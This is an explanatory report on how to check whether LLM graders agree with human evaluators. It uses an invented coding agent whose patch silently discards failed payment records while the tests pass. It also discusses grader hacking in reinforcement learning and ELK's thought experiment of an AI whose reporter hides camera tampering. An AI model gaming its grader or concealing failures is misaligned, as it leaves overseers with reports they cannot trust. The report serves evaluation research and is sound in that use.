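# How to tell whether a model grader is aligned with a human evaluator

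## What a model grader does and what it hands back

A model grader is a language model that evaluates another model's work. It receives a piece of work and some criteria, and it returns a score, a label or a choice, usually with an explanation. Researchers mostly call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They also call the grader a generative reward model when it supplies the reward in training. The grader stands in for a human evaluator, the person or panel whose standards it should apply. This report calls the model being evaluated the agent, whether it wrote one short answer or spent hours working in a code repository.

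People hand this job to models because the other options run out quickly. Where a task has one right answer, a few lines of code can check it. An essay or a research report allows no such check, and the older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an output shares with a reference text and so mark down a good paraphrase. Human experts can judge such work, but their reviews are expensive and slow to obtain, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes. The switch to graders has been fast. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation and found model graders in under 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when human evaluation stood at 43%. (They used language models to read the papers, and checked the readings against 110 papers that people had annotated.)

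### What goes in and what comes out

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, write the grader as a function. With G for the grader, it reads:

(Y, E, F) = G(T, C, X, R)

The grader takes the type of evaluation T (score one output, compare two or rank several), the criteria C, the work X and an optional reference R, such as a model answer. It returns a result Y (the verdict), an explanation E (the reasons for the verdict) and feedback F (a recommendation on what the agent should change). Many graders return only one or two of these.

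Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, print a complete grader prompt. It contains the agent's instruction, the agent's response, a reference answer that would earn full marks, and a rubric (the written criteria) that describes each score from 1 to 5. The grader must write feedback that follows the rubric, then give a whole-number score.

A reference answer can prevent many grading errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, twice each, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. The wrong answer in the prompt could mislead it even on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then added that solution to the prompt as a reference, it failed in 3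 of 20 trials.

Whoever sets up the grader also has to decide which part of an agent's work it sees. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and which tools it called, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript by saying the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

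A model grader often gives its verdict, rationale and recommendation in a single paragraph. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compares two answers about how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. It picks the second, giving as its reason that the first is repetitive and lacks clear examples, and recommends adding relevant and accurate ones to the first. The study's well-known agreement figures cover only the verdict.

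### A patch that hides its failures

In an invented example, a company's nightly job reads payment records from a file and, when it can't parse one, stops and reports the line number. One night it stops on a stray blank line, and a developer asks a coding agent for a fix. The agent wraps the parsing step in a handler that catches every error, discards it and moves on to the next record, so the job now skips damaged payment records without reporting them. The tests all pass because they check only that the job finishes and that the good records arrive.

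The human evaluator, a senior engineer, rejects the patch because it hides failures, and asks the agent to put the error handling back. The grader also rejects the patch, but its rationale is that the new code has no comments, and it recommends adding some.

The grader's and the engineer's verdicts match, but their reasons and recommendations are unrelated. Suppose the agent follows the grader's recommendation, adds two comments above the handler and resubmits. The grader now accepts the patch, but the engineer rejects it again because payments still vanish.

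Anthropic describes coding evaluations as typically combining unit tests for correctness with a model grader that uses a rubric for code quality. In the patch case, the tests have already missed the problem, so the grader is the last automatic check.

### Scoring one output or choosing between two

The grader in the patch case looks at a single output and passes or fails it. It could instead compare two patches and pick the better one. This suits subtle differences, because it is often easier to tell which of two summaries reads better than to say whether either deserves a 7. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. The order of presentation can also decide the result. Zheng and colleagues showed graders two similar answers and then the same two in reverse order. GPT-4 picked the same answer both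 times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in 24%. These were 2023 models, and the answers were so close that people could not always tell which was better. The remedy is still useful, though, and consists of running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Scoring grades one output at a time, so there is no order to swap. But what a 4 means depends on the rubric and the model that applies it, so scores can drift when someone replaces the model. Scoring and pairwise comparison can also disagree. Li and colleagues note that a grader may give output A a 5 and output B a 4, yet fail to prefer A when it sees them side by side. How often this happens depends heavily on close calls. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's scores agreed with its pairwise choices in 97% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 70% when they were included.

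If a model grader only picks the better of two patches, its choice doesn't show whether that patch is good enough, because both may be bad.

### Measuring, training and advising

The simplest use of a grader is measurement. A team runs a model on a set of tasks, collects the grader's verdicts and reports the average. The rationales may help with debugging, but they do not affect the average. Some errors also cancel out, so a grader that is too harsh on some tasks and too lenient on others can still produce the right pass rate.

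A grader's errors are more dangerous when its scores are used as rewards in training, because they then change the agent. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned high scores. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a service, now being wound down, in which a separate model reads the output and returns a list of reasoning steps and a number, and the number is the reward. Other systems use a reward model that isn't prompted with criteria. Its training data determine what it rewards, and it usually gives no explanation, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes. In either design, the agent can learn to produce whatever the grader scores too highly. OpenAI calls this "grader hacking", and its symptom is a model that scores well with the grader but badly with human experts.

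When a grader's role is to advise, the most important part of its output is the written explanation. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes one such grader. A developer writes a rubric, an agent produces something, and a separate grader checks the result against each criterion. The grader works in its own context window (the text a model has in front of it) so that the agent's implementation choices do not influence it. It returns "satisfied" or "needs_revision" with an explanation. The company's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, says the grader "pinpoints what needs to change". The explanation goes back to the agent for another attempt, with a limit of three iterations by default and twenty at most.

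The patch case causes harm in a loop like this one, where the agent acts on the grader's feedback. The agent responds to the rejection by adding comments, and the grader returns "satisfied" in the next round. In a benchmark, the same rejection would have counted as a correct verdict and done no harm.

### The 80% figure

People usually justify using model graders by citing a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. For their benchmark, MT-Bench, they wrote 80 two-turn questions in categories such as writing, maths and coding, and had six models answer them. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with these people more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

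The headline figure of 80% agreement between GPT-4 and humans depends on excluding ties. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 matched the human choice in 85% of cases and humans matched each other in 81%, but these figures leave out every comparison in which either judge picked no winner. That removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a human. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, where random guessing would give 33%. Under both counts, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

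Easy cases also raised agreement. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not tuned for conversation, and agreement rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. The votes also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one overall preference, and the study largely did not cover safety.

People later treated this careful study of a narrow question as grounds for using model graders in general. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe how early findings of this kind, in which a grader's results correlated with human judgments, led academia and industry to adopt graders across tasks. Yet only 254 (37%) of the 679 papers with a model grader in the survey by Yang and colleagues explicitly compared it with human judgments. In October 2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026),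 a study of an AI dental-hygiene coach, still introduced graders with the 80% figure, though it then listed their known biases.

That result is old, and GPT-4 is now several generations behind. Later graders have often done better. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders and classed many, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, as "human-like" in their agreement with people on its data, though those models are now dated too. Even with a stronger grader, the old percentage can't be assumed to hold for other tasks, because agreement also depends on what the grader has to judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) kept the same items, five graders and three humans, and changed only the rubric. Agreement between graders and humans was 88% of the level among the humans themselves on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

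Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found that agreement between model graders and humans varied even more across 20 datasets. On a scale that corrects for chance, GPT-4o's agreement with humans was 0.84 on one instruction-following dataset and 0.05 on a set of dialogue labels, where individual people's agreement with their own group was 0.58. They advised validating a grader on the particular task before using it, which is still sound advice.

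### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences, separates two properties of a test. Reliability means that the same procedure gives the same result each time, and random error reduces it. Validity means that the result reflects what the test should measure. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that systematic error threatens validity, and that repeating the test will not expose this error.

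Reliability is easy to check by running the grader several times on the same work, with no human involved, but a consistent grader can still disagree with human evaluators. Yamauchi and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response five times and measured the consistency of the scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores. With a rubric and a reference answer in the prompt, alpha was 0.908 and the correlation with human scores was 0.666. Without either, alpha fell only slightly, to 0.896, while the correlation fell to 0.487, so a team that tracked only consistency would hardly have noticed the change.

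*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a starker example. Two small graders gave the same score all three times on 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, but their scores correlated with the average of nine people's scores at only 0.275 and 0.340. Both graders were weak by current standards, so the results illustrate the difference between consistency and agreement with people but provide little evidence about today's graders.

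The same objection applies to agreement among several graders, because they may share an error. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model graders agreed on how comprehensive the legal reasoning was far more (alpha 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09). Each grader correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations are low partly because the humans agreed too little to form a clear consensus.

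Validating a grader for one job does not validate it for another. In measurement theory, validity concerns how people interpret scores in a given context. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) objects that users often treat a model grader as validated by earlier studies and move it to new tasks without checking it again. The same problem arises when the task stays the same and only the use changes. Suppose the grader in the patch case grades the patch ten times and rejects it every time for the missing comments. The grader is perfectly reliable, and a team that only wants to count bad patches gets the right count, but an agent that relies on the grader's reason to decide what to fix gets the wrong answer every time.

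## What it would mean to share a human's standard

A team that calls its grader "aligned" with its reviewers could be claiming any of five things, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would prove each one wrong. In the patch case, where the senior engineer rejects a fix because it hides failures, the answers look like this:

| What "aligned" may claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
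| The grader gives the human's verdicts on the cases someone has checked | Too many mismatches on those cases |
| It gives the human's verdicts on new and altered cases | A fresh patch that splits them, or an edit that changes the engineer's verdict but not the grader's |
| It states the human's reasons | A rationale that leaves out the hidden failures |
| The human's reasons produce its verdict | Someone restores the error reporting, which satisfies the engineer, and the grader still rejects the patch |
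| Its recommendations lead to work the human accepts | The agent does exactly what the grader recommended, and the engineer rejects the result |

How many mismatches are too many depends on how often two engineers would disagree with each other.

The reason a grader states may not be the one that determines its verdict. In the patch case, the grader's rationale cited missing comments, and its verdict changed once the agent added some. Researchers call such a rationale faithful because it accurately describes what determined the verdict, but the engineer had a different reason. Another grader might write that the patch hides failures, a stock phrase in code review, even though its verdict depended on the comments. Its rationale would match the engineer's, and nobody would find the problem without editing the patch and grading it again.

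A grader can satisfy a demanding one of the five claims and fail an easier one. It can list all the engineer's objections and still pass the patch because it counts them as minor. A grader that returns only a score states no reasons, yet it may respond to the same feature that troubles the engineer. Another may reject the patch for the engineer's own reason and then recommend writing every damaged record to the log in full, including card numbers, which the engineer would never allow. A grader with a poor rationale may also give good advice, such as restoring the old parser and skipping only blank lines. Real models show some of this independence between the claims. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), a study of moral judgments, found two models that matched people's verdicts almost equally often but differed substantially in how closely their stated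 reasons matched people's.

Researchers test some of these claims far more than others. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference such as crowd or expert judgments, but only 33 asked for justifications. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a similar focus in work on graders, where early studies reported correlations with human ratings. These correlations show what measurement theory calls convergent validity, which only helps if the human ratings are themselves valid. They doubt that many of the ratings are, because annotators often work from vague instructions and interpret the same criterion differently.

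### A hundred matching verdicts

A grader can match the human on every checked case and still follow a different rule. Suppose the engineer and the grader review the same 100 patches and reject the same 40. The engineer rejects any patch that hides failures from the people who run the job. The grader rejects any patch with an empty handler, meaning code that catches an error and does nothing with it. Their verdicts match because all 40 bad patches hide failures with an empty handler, and none of the other 60 contains one.

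Patch 101 has no error handler. It checks the format of each line before parsing and skips any line that looks wrong, so no error occurs and damaged payments still disappear. The engineer rejects it, but the grader accepts it. Patch 102 deletes a temporary file and ignores the error that appears if the file is already gone. The engineer accepts it, but the grader rejects it because it contains an empty handler. Another thousand patches like the first hundred would not have revealed either disagreement.

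Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic version of this puzzle in *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2, does so correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in 1982 with an invented operation called quus:

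x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

An evaluator's past verdicts fit more than one rule, as an example from Kripke shows. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 here. Every sum the person had done before fits both operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and full access to their own mind, and asks what fact about them makes "plus" mean addition. The sceptic concludes that there is none. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but anyone validating a grader needs only the earlier point that the same past answers fit both rules.

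People learn a general instruction and not just a list of answers, but the sceptic objects that any instruction they cite also has to be interpreted. The grader's equivalent of that instruction is its rubric, which it has to interpret too. Adding "reject patches that hide failures" to the rubric rules out the empty-handler rule, but the grader still has to decide whether a patch hides a failure if it records the failure in a log file that nobody opens.

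Another natural approach is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. In practice this rules out oddities like quus, though Kripke doesn't think it answers the sceptic. With the patches, this preference would favour the wrong rule, because checking for an empty handler is simpler than working out who will learn of a failure.

Kripke's own answer depends on other people. We say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough and their mistakes aren't bizarre, and we correct them when they go wrong. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point out that a model under test has no such community to judge and correct it. It is tested against a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgments about a fixed set of cases. Last year's verdicts can't show how the engineer would judge patch 101, so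 someone has to ask the engineer.

Barman and colleagues also report that models that had learned addition on numbers up to a certain length were almost always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Because this result is about arithmetic, it gives no estimate of how often graders fail in this way. But it suggests testing for the failure by keeping the rule fixed and extending the range of cases. For a grader, this means keeping the same fault and changing its form, as patch 101 does.

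The hundred matches are still good evidence of a low mismatch rate, whichever rule the grader follows, as long as the patches keep coming from the same source. If the patches were a random sample, a grader that disagreed with the engineer on 3% of such work would have less than a 5% chance of matching all 100 verdicts.

### When different reasons are good enough

People often reach the same legal decision for different reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement and argues that legal systems depend on it. Some people want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine, and both groups can support the same law. Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission. Its seven members had different views on how to rank crimes by severity and no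 evidence linking fine differences in punishment to crime prevention, so they gave up on a general theory and based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein argues that people who must decide many cases quickly often can't do better, and that a deeper theory would start disputes they don't need to resolve to reach a decision.

Code reviewers may also reject the same patch for different reasons, one because it makes faults hard to trace and another because the accounts won't balance at the end of the month. They don't expect each other's reasons to match, so it seems excessive to expect a grader's reasons to match a human's, at least where people use only its verdict.

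This is a good argument, but it supports less than it seems to. The agreements Sunstein describes usually include a narrow, low-level reason as well as the result, and leave only the deeper theory open. The two engineers share such a reason, since both object that payments vanish without a report. The grader that penalizes missing comments has a different reason, so it agrees with them only on the result.

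Sunstein also holds that applying a past decision to a new case requires a reason. A judge has to say why the old case was decided as it was, and then whether the same reason applies to the new one. At patch 101, the reason "payments vanish without a report" leads to the right answer, while "there is an empty handler" leads to the wrong one. Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. Sunstein concedes that the Sentencing Commission's averages may have incorporated ignorance or prejudice.

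How closely a grader's reasons need to match a human's therefore depends on the grader's job. For measurement, Sunstein's argument mostly holds. A team that wants to know the share of bad patches needs the right verdicts, and the empty-handler rule gives them as long as the agent keeps hiding failures in the same way. The rule may stop working when the team switches to an agent that behaves differently, so the team then needs a new sample of human verdicts, even if the grader and its rubric haven't changed.

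Training is a different case, even though only a number reaches the agent, because rewards from the empty-handler rule would push the agent towards patches like number 101, which hide failures and still pass. The hundred matching verdicts were on the old agent's patches, so they are little evidence that the rule would match the human's verdicts on the trained agent's patches.

Sunstein's argument doesn't apply in the same way to a grader that advises the agent, because the agent acts on the reason it receives. But the grader's deeper reasons still don't have to match the engineer's. Suppose the grader tells the agent to report each skipped record with its line number because auditors will want it, while the engineer wants the same report for debugging. The agent makes the same change either way, and the engineer accepts it.

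A grader's reasons can also be evidence when nobody can check enough of its verdicts. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities make a similar argument about moral judgment in a *Nature* paper. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they think proof of a model's competence is probably the best evidence that it will perform reliably at scale. If a grader's rationale identifies the hidden failures, there are some grounds to expect the right verdict on patch 101, provided the stated reason is what determines its verdicts.

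### Predicting the reviewer or applying the standard

These examples all assume that the engineer's verdict is right by the engineer's own standard, but tired reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an engineer reviews 200 patches and accepts six very long ones after missing a bug near the end of each that would normally mean rejection. A grader that has learned to predict this engineer, including the tendency to miss late bugs in long patches, accepts all six and matches the engineer on all 200 patches. A grader that applies the engineer's standard rejects the six and matches on only 194, or 97%. A team that ranks graders by agreement will therefore pick the first grader, even though it accepts patches that fail the engineer's standard.

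Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to answer Kripke's sceptic. One proposal is that the answers people are disposed to give fix what they mean by "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If this person's dispositions fix what they mean by "plus", then 28 is correct. We need a standard that the person can fail to meet in order to call it a mistake.

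*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the difference between predicting and applying in a harder setting. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would make the diamond look safe by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. The designers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who watched the video.

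The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms, so its answers are what a person should believe. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video. Where people labelled the training examples correctly, both methods give the same answers, so those examples can't show which one the reporter has learned. Where people made a mistake, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. If the AI finds tampering after training that is too subtle for people to notice, the translator would report it, but the simulator would say the diamond is safe.

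The vault is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. It is useful for graders mainly because it shows how much improving the labels can achieve. With shorter shifts and a second reader, reviewers would catch many bugs like the six the engineer missed, which would remove part of the advantage of copying. These changes wouldn't help with faults that no reviewer can find.

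Changing the training reward is difficult too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers favouring reporters whose answers are sensitive to the AI's internal state, since a simulator should need only the video. A simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reporting what the AI knows.

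Predicting the engineer more precisely doesn't reveal the standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases and lapses included. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

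p(R) = π.

They prove that for any behaviour and any R, some planner makes this equation true. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So an observer who could predict every one of the engineer's verdicts would still not have ruled out any standard.

At least three accounts fit the 200 verdicts. The engineer may want to keep bugs out but sometimes miss them when tired. Or the engineer may accept bugs near the end of long patches and have made no mistakes. Or the engineer may want bad code and fail to get it nearly every time. The third is absurd, but the verdicts don't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help, because an account without mistakes is simpler than the realistic one, and the account with reversed preferences is about as simple. The observer has to add what they call a normative assumption, which observation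 can't supply. For code review, a sensible one is that a verdict counts as a mistake if the engineer withdraws it after seeing the bug.

### Instructions, intentions and preferences

Someone still has to decide which of the human's wishes the grader should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could be aligned with, and four of them matter here.

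The narrowest target is the human's instructions. If the rubric bans empty handlers and the grader applies it literally, patch 101 passes. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A more mundane problem is that graders may not receive the same instructions as the humans. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at SummEval, a benchmark of summaries with human ratings, whose annotators used a written definition of fluency. Of three later papers that had model graders rate fluency on it, one used that definition, one wrote its own and one gave none. A low correlation between human and model ratings might then mean only that people and graders were rating different things.

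A grader that follows intentions judges by what the rubric's author meant. The author banned empty handlers because they hide failures, so the grader fails patch 101. People usually want a rubric applied this way, but an intention can rest on a mistake. An author who wrongly believes that another system reports every skipped payment may intend patch 101 to pass.

Revealed preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour. Here they are the verdicts the engineer gave, including those that missed bugs. Agreement statistics measure how well a grader matches these verdicts. Gabriel objects that behaviour reveals little about situations people rarely meet, such as emergencies, and that people often choose badly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment. They are still the right target for some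 graders. If a shop wants to know which of two replies its customers will choose, its grader should predict that choice even when it is a bad one.

Informed preferences are what the engineer would want if rational and fully informed. By that standard, the six long patches fail. This seems the right target for code review, but as Gabriel notes, it requires a corrective filter on the preferences people actually show, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. It also lets the team excuse any mismatch by saying that a better-informed engineer would have sided with the grader. The team can check this by showing the engineer the bug and asking again. If the engineer still approves the patch, the mismatch counts against the grader.

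## Collecting the human's verdicts, reasons and recommendations

To check a grader against the engineer, a team needs a record, called the human reference, of the engineer's verdicts on a set of patches, the reasons for them and recommendations to the agent. Faults in this record are easy to miss because a grader that shares them scores better, as when it also accepts the six long patches that the engineer wrongly accepted.

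### Whose standard counts

An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Adding more reviewers won't settle the disagreement, since the two are judging different things. Someone with authority over the service has to decide what the answer should achieve.

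The team can then choose between experts and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared both groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and the model. Crowd workers were less reliable. The model tended to agree with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67), but this pattern was much weaker for crowd workers (0.17).

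The experts' agreement with each other depended heavily on the question. It was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, which shows up as questions in the text, and 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of them. A rubric about something visible in the work will produce more consistent verdicts to compare the model grader against, whoever the evaluator is.

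Experts also disagree more on hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts with doctorates labeled texts from two earlier studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, but only 60% where the models were divided. Crowd workers' agreement was fairly low on both kinds of text, so their disagreements were little help in identifying the hard texts.

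For some graders, though, ordinary users are the right people to ask. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that lay users emphasised clarity, format and tone, and paid less attention to technical correctness. They are therefore well suited to judging whether a citizen could follow the chatbot's instructions, but not to judging the payment patch. The relevant expertise may also be non-academic. Chehbouni and colleagues cite strong disagreement over the same material between annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity and those who weren't. Their checklist asks teams to disclose their own backgrounds.

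### Choosing the cases

A random sample of recent work shows how often the grader and the human agree in ordinary use, but it may include few or no rare failures. If 1 patch in 100 hides failures, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them, and roughly one sample in eight will contain none. The team therefore also needs a set of deliberately chosen difficult cases. It can take some from past incidents and find others by running several models on a large pool and keeping the cases where their verdicts differ, since experts often disagree on these too. Comparing models misses any error they all make, so someone should also write cases by hand, such as patch 101, which hides failures without an error handler.

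The team should report the two sets separately. Suppose a grader matches the engineer on 98% of ordinary patches but only half of those that hide failures. It would match the engineer 74% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 97.5% of the time in daily use, where 1 patch in 100 hides failures. Someone who saw only the 74% would badly underestimate everyday agreement, and someone who saw only the 97.5% wouldn't know that the grader is no better than a coin toss on the failure the engineer cares about most.

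### Recording the human's view before showing the grader's

The verdict, reasons and recommendation belong in separate fields. For the payment patch, the engineer would enter "reject" as the verdict, "damaged payments disappear without a report" as the reason, and "put the error handling back" as the recommendation. It also helps to ask which reasons would justify rejection on their own, because reviewers often add minor complaints to a major one.

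A verdict alone may not show why the evaluator gave it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine programmers who graded a model's outputs, one participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because they thought the output was bad. Anyone checking a model grader against that grade alone would have counted an accurate "good" as an error.

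Showing people the grader's reasons and asking whether they accept them takes less work than having them write their own, but people can easily accept a reason that played no part in their verdict. Asked about the payment patch, the engineer might well agree that it lacks comments and that this is a fair criticism. The grader would then get full marks for its rationale, and nobody would have recorded the vanishing payments. Written reasons can instead understate agreement, because people leave things out. The engineer may not mention a security problem that the grader found, yet agree at once that it matters.

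A team can get both kinds of evidence by asking in the right order. The engineer first writes down a verdict, reasons and a recommendation, and the team locks that entry. The engineer sees the grader's reasons only after that, and marks each one as true or false, and as important or unimportant to the verdict. If this changes the engineer's mind, the team records the new verdict and keeps the old one.

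The order matters because suggestions strongly affect what people record. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources, and marked which of 20 labels applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

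When crowd workers saw no suggestions from GPT-4, their labels overlapped with its labels by 40%. When they saw its suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels. When Llama 3.1 made the suggestions, its score rose by about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79.

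The suggestions didn't make the workers less attentive. They failed attention questions about as often with suggestions as without, took no less time, and reported more confidence. But the number of excerpts labeled as coming from people who based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, which would change what a health department learned from the conversations.

The assisted labels were no longer independent of the model, which makes them unsuitable for testing it. They weren't necessarily worse, since some suggestions may have pointed workers to labels they had overlooked, and the experiment can't settle this. Agreement among the workers doesn't show that their labels are reliable, because people who see the same suggestion tend to agree with each other. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and Schroeder and colleagues didn't test experts, who may resist suggestions better. Until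 someone shows that they do, a reference that experts made by approving a grader's output deserves the same suspicion.

### Several people per case, with their disagreements kept

One person's verdict is a noisy measure of that person's own standard. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a study of demographic framing in model outputs, an annotator unknowingly rated some items twice. The two ratings were identical 54.2% of the time and within one point 86.1% of the time. If a grader's rating differs from a single rating by this annotator, the annotator's inconsistency might be the reason.

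Having several people judge each case reduces this noise, but teams often lose much of the benefit by storing only the majority verdict. Suppose three engineers review the payment patch. Two accept it because the tests pass, and the third rejects it because payments vanish. The majority verdict is "accept", which is wrong by all three engineers' standards, since the first two would change their minds if they saw what the third had noticed. The team could see this mistake if it also stored each engineer's reasons.

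According to the Hindustan Times piece, the right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. A reviewer who overlooked a fact can correct the verdict. If the rubric never mentioned deadlines, its author should add them and someone should recheck the earlier cases. If the request was too vague to answer, the agent should have asked for clarification. If reviewers disagree about whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try troubleshooting first, the company has to set a policy.

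Some disagreements remain after these steps. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as part of its subject, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators. Keeping each person's verdict under a separate identifier takes almost no effort and lets the team check later whether a grader matches one group of reviewers but not another.

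### When more than one verdict is defensible

A single reviewer can also find two verdicts reasonable. If a patch records each failure in a log file that nobody opens, an engineer may think "yes, this hides failures" and "no, it doesn't" are both fair answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating forms allow only one answer, which is called forced choice. The alternative is to ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable, which is called the response set.

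In an invented example, two graders judge whether each of 100 patches hides failures. The example shows how forced choice can lead to picking the wrong grader.

| | 60 clean patches | 20 that discard errors | 20 that use the unread log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, one answer | No | Yes | No |
| Engineers, all reasonable answers | No | Yes | Yes or no |
| Grader A, one answer | No | Yes | No |
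| Grader A, all reasonable answers | No | Yes | No |
| Grader B, one answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grader B, all reasonable answers | No | Yes | Yes or no |

Under forced choice, grader A matches the engineers on all 100 patches and grader B on only 80, so the team picks A. But if the team wants to hold back every patch that might reasonably count as hiding failures, B is the better choice. The engineers' full answers put 40 patches in that group, and B finds all 40 while A finds only 20. B interprets the patches as the engineers do and differs only in which label it tends to choose when it must pick one.

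More forced-choice ratings wouldn't fix this. For a yes-or-no question, the model that Guerdan and colleagues use comes down to

share answering yes = share who accept only yes + f × share who accept both,

where f is the chance that someone who accepts both answers picks yes. In their illustration, 30% of raters accept both and f is 50%. If the other raters split evenly, with 35% accepting only yes, then 35% + 15% = 50% answer yes. A group in which half accept only yes and half accept only no gives the same 50%. Yet 65% of the first group consider yes reasonable, against 50% of the second. A moderator who removes a comment when at least 60% of raters could reasonably call it toxic would remove it in the first case and keep it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers determine the response sets only if the instructions fully specify what to do when several answers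 seem right.

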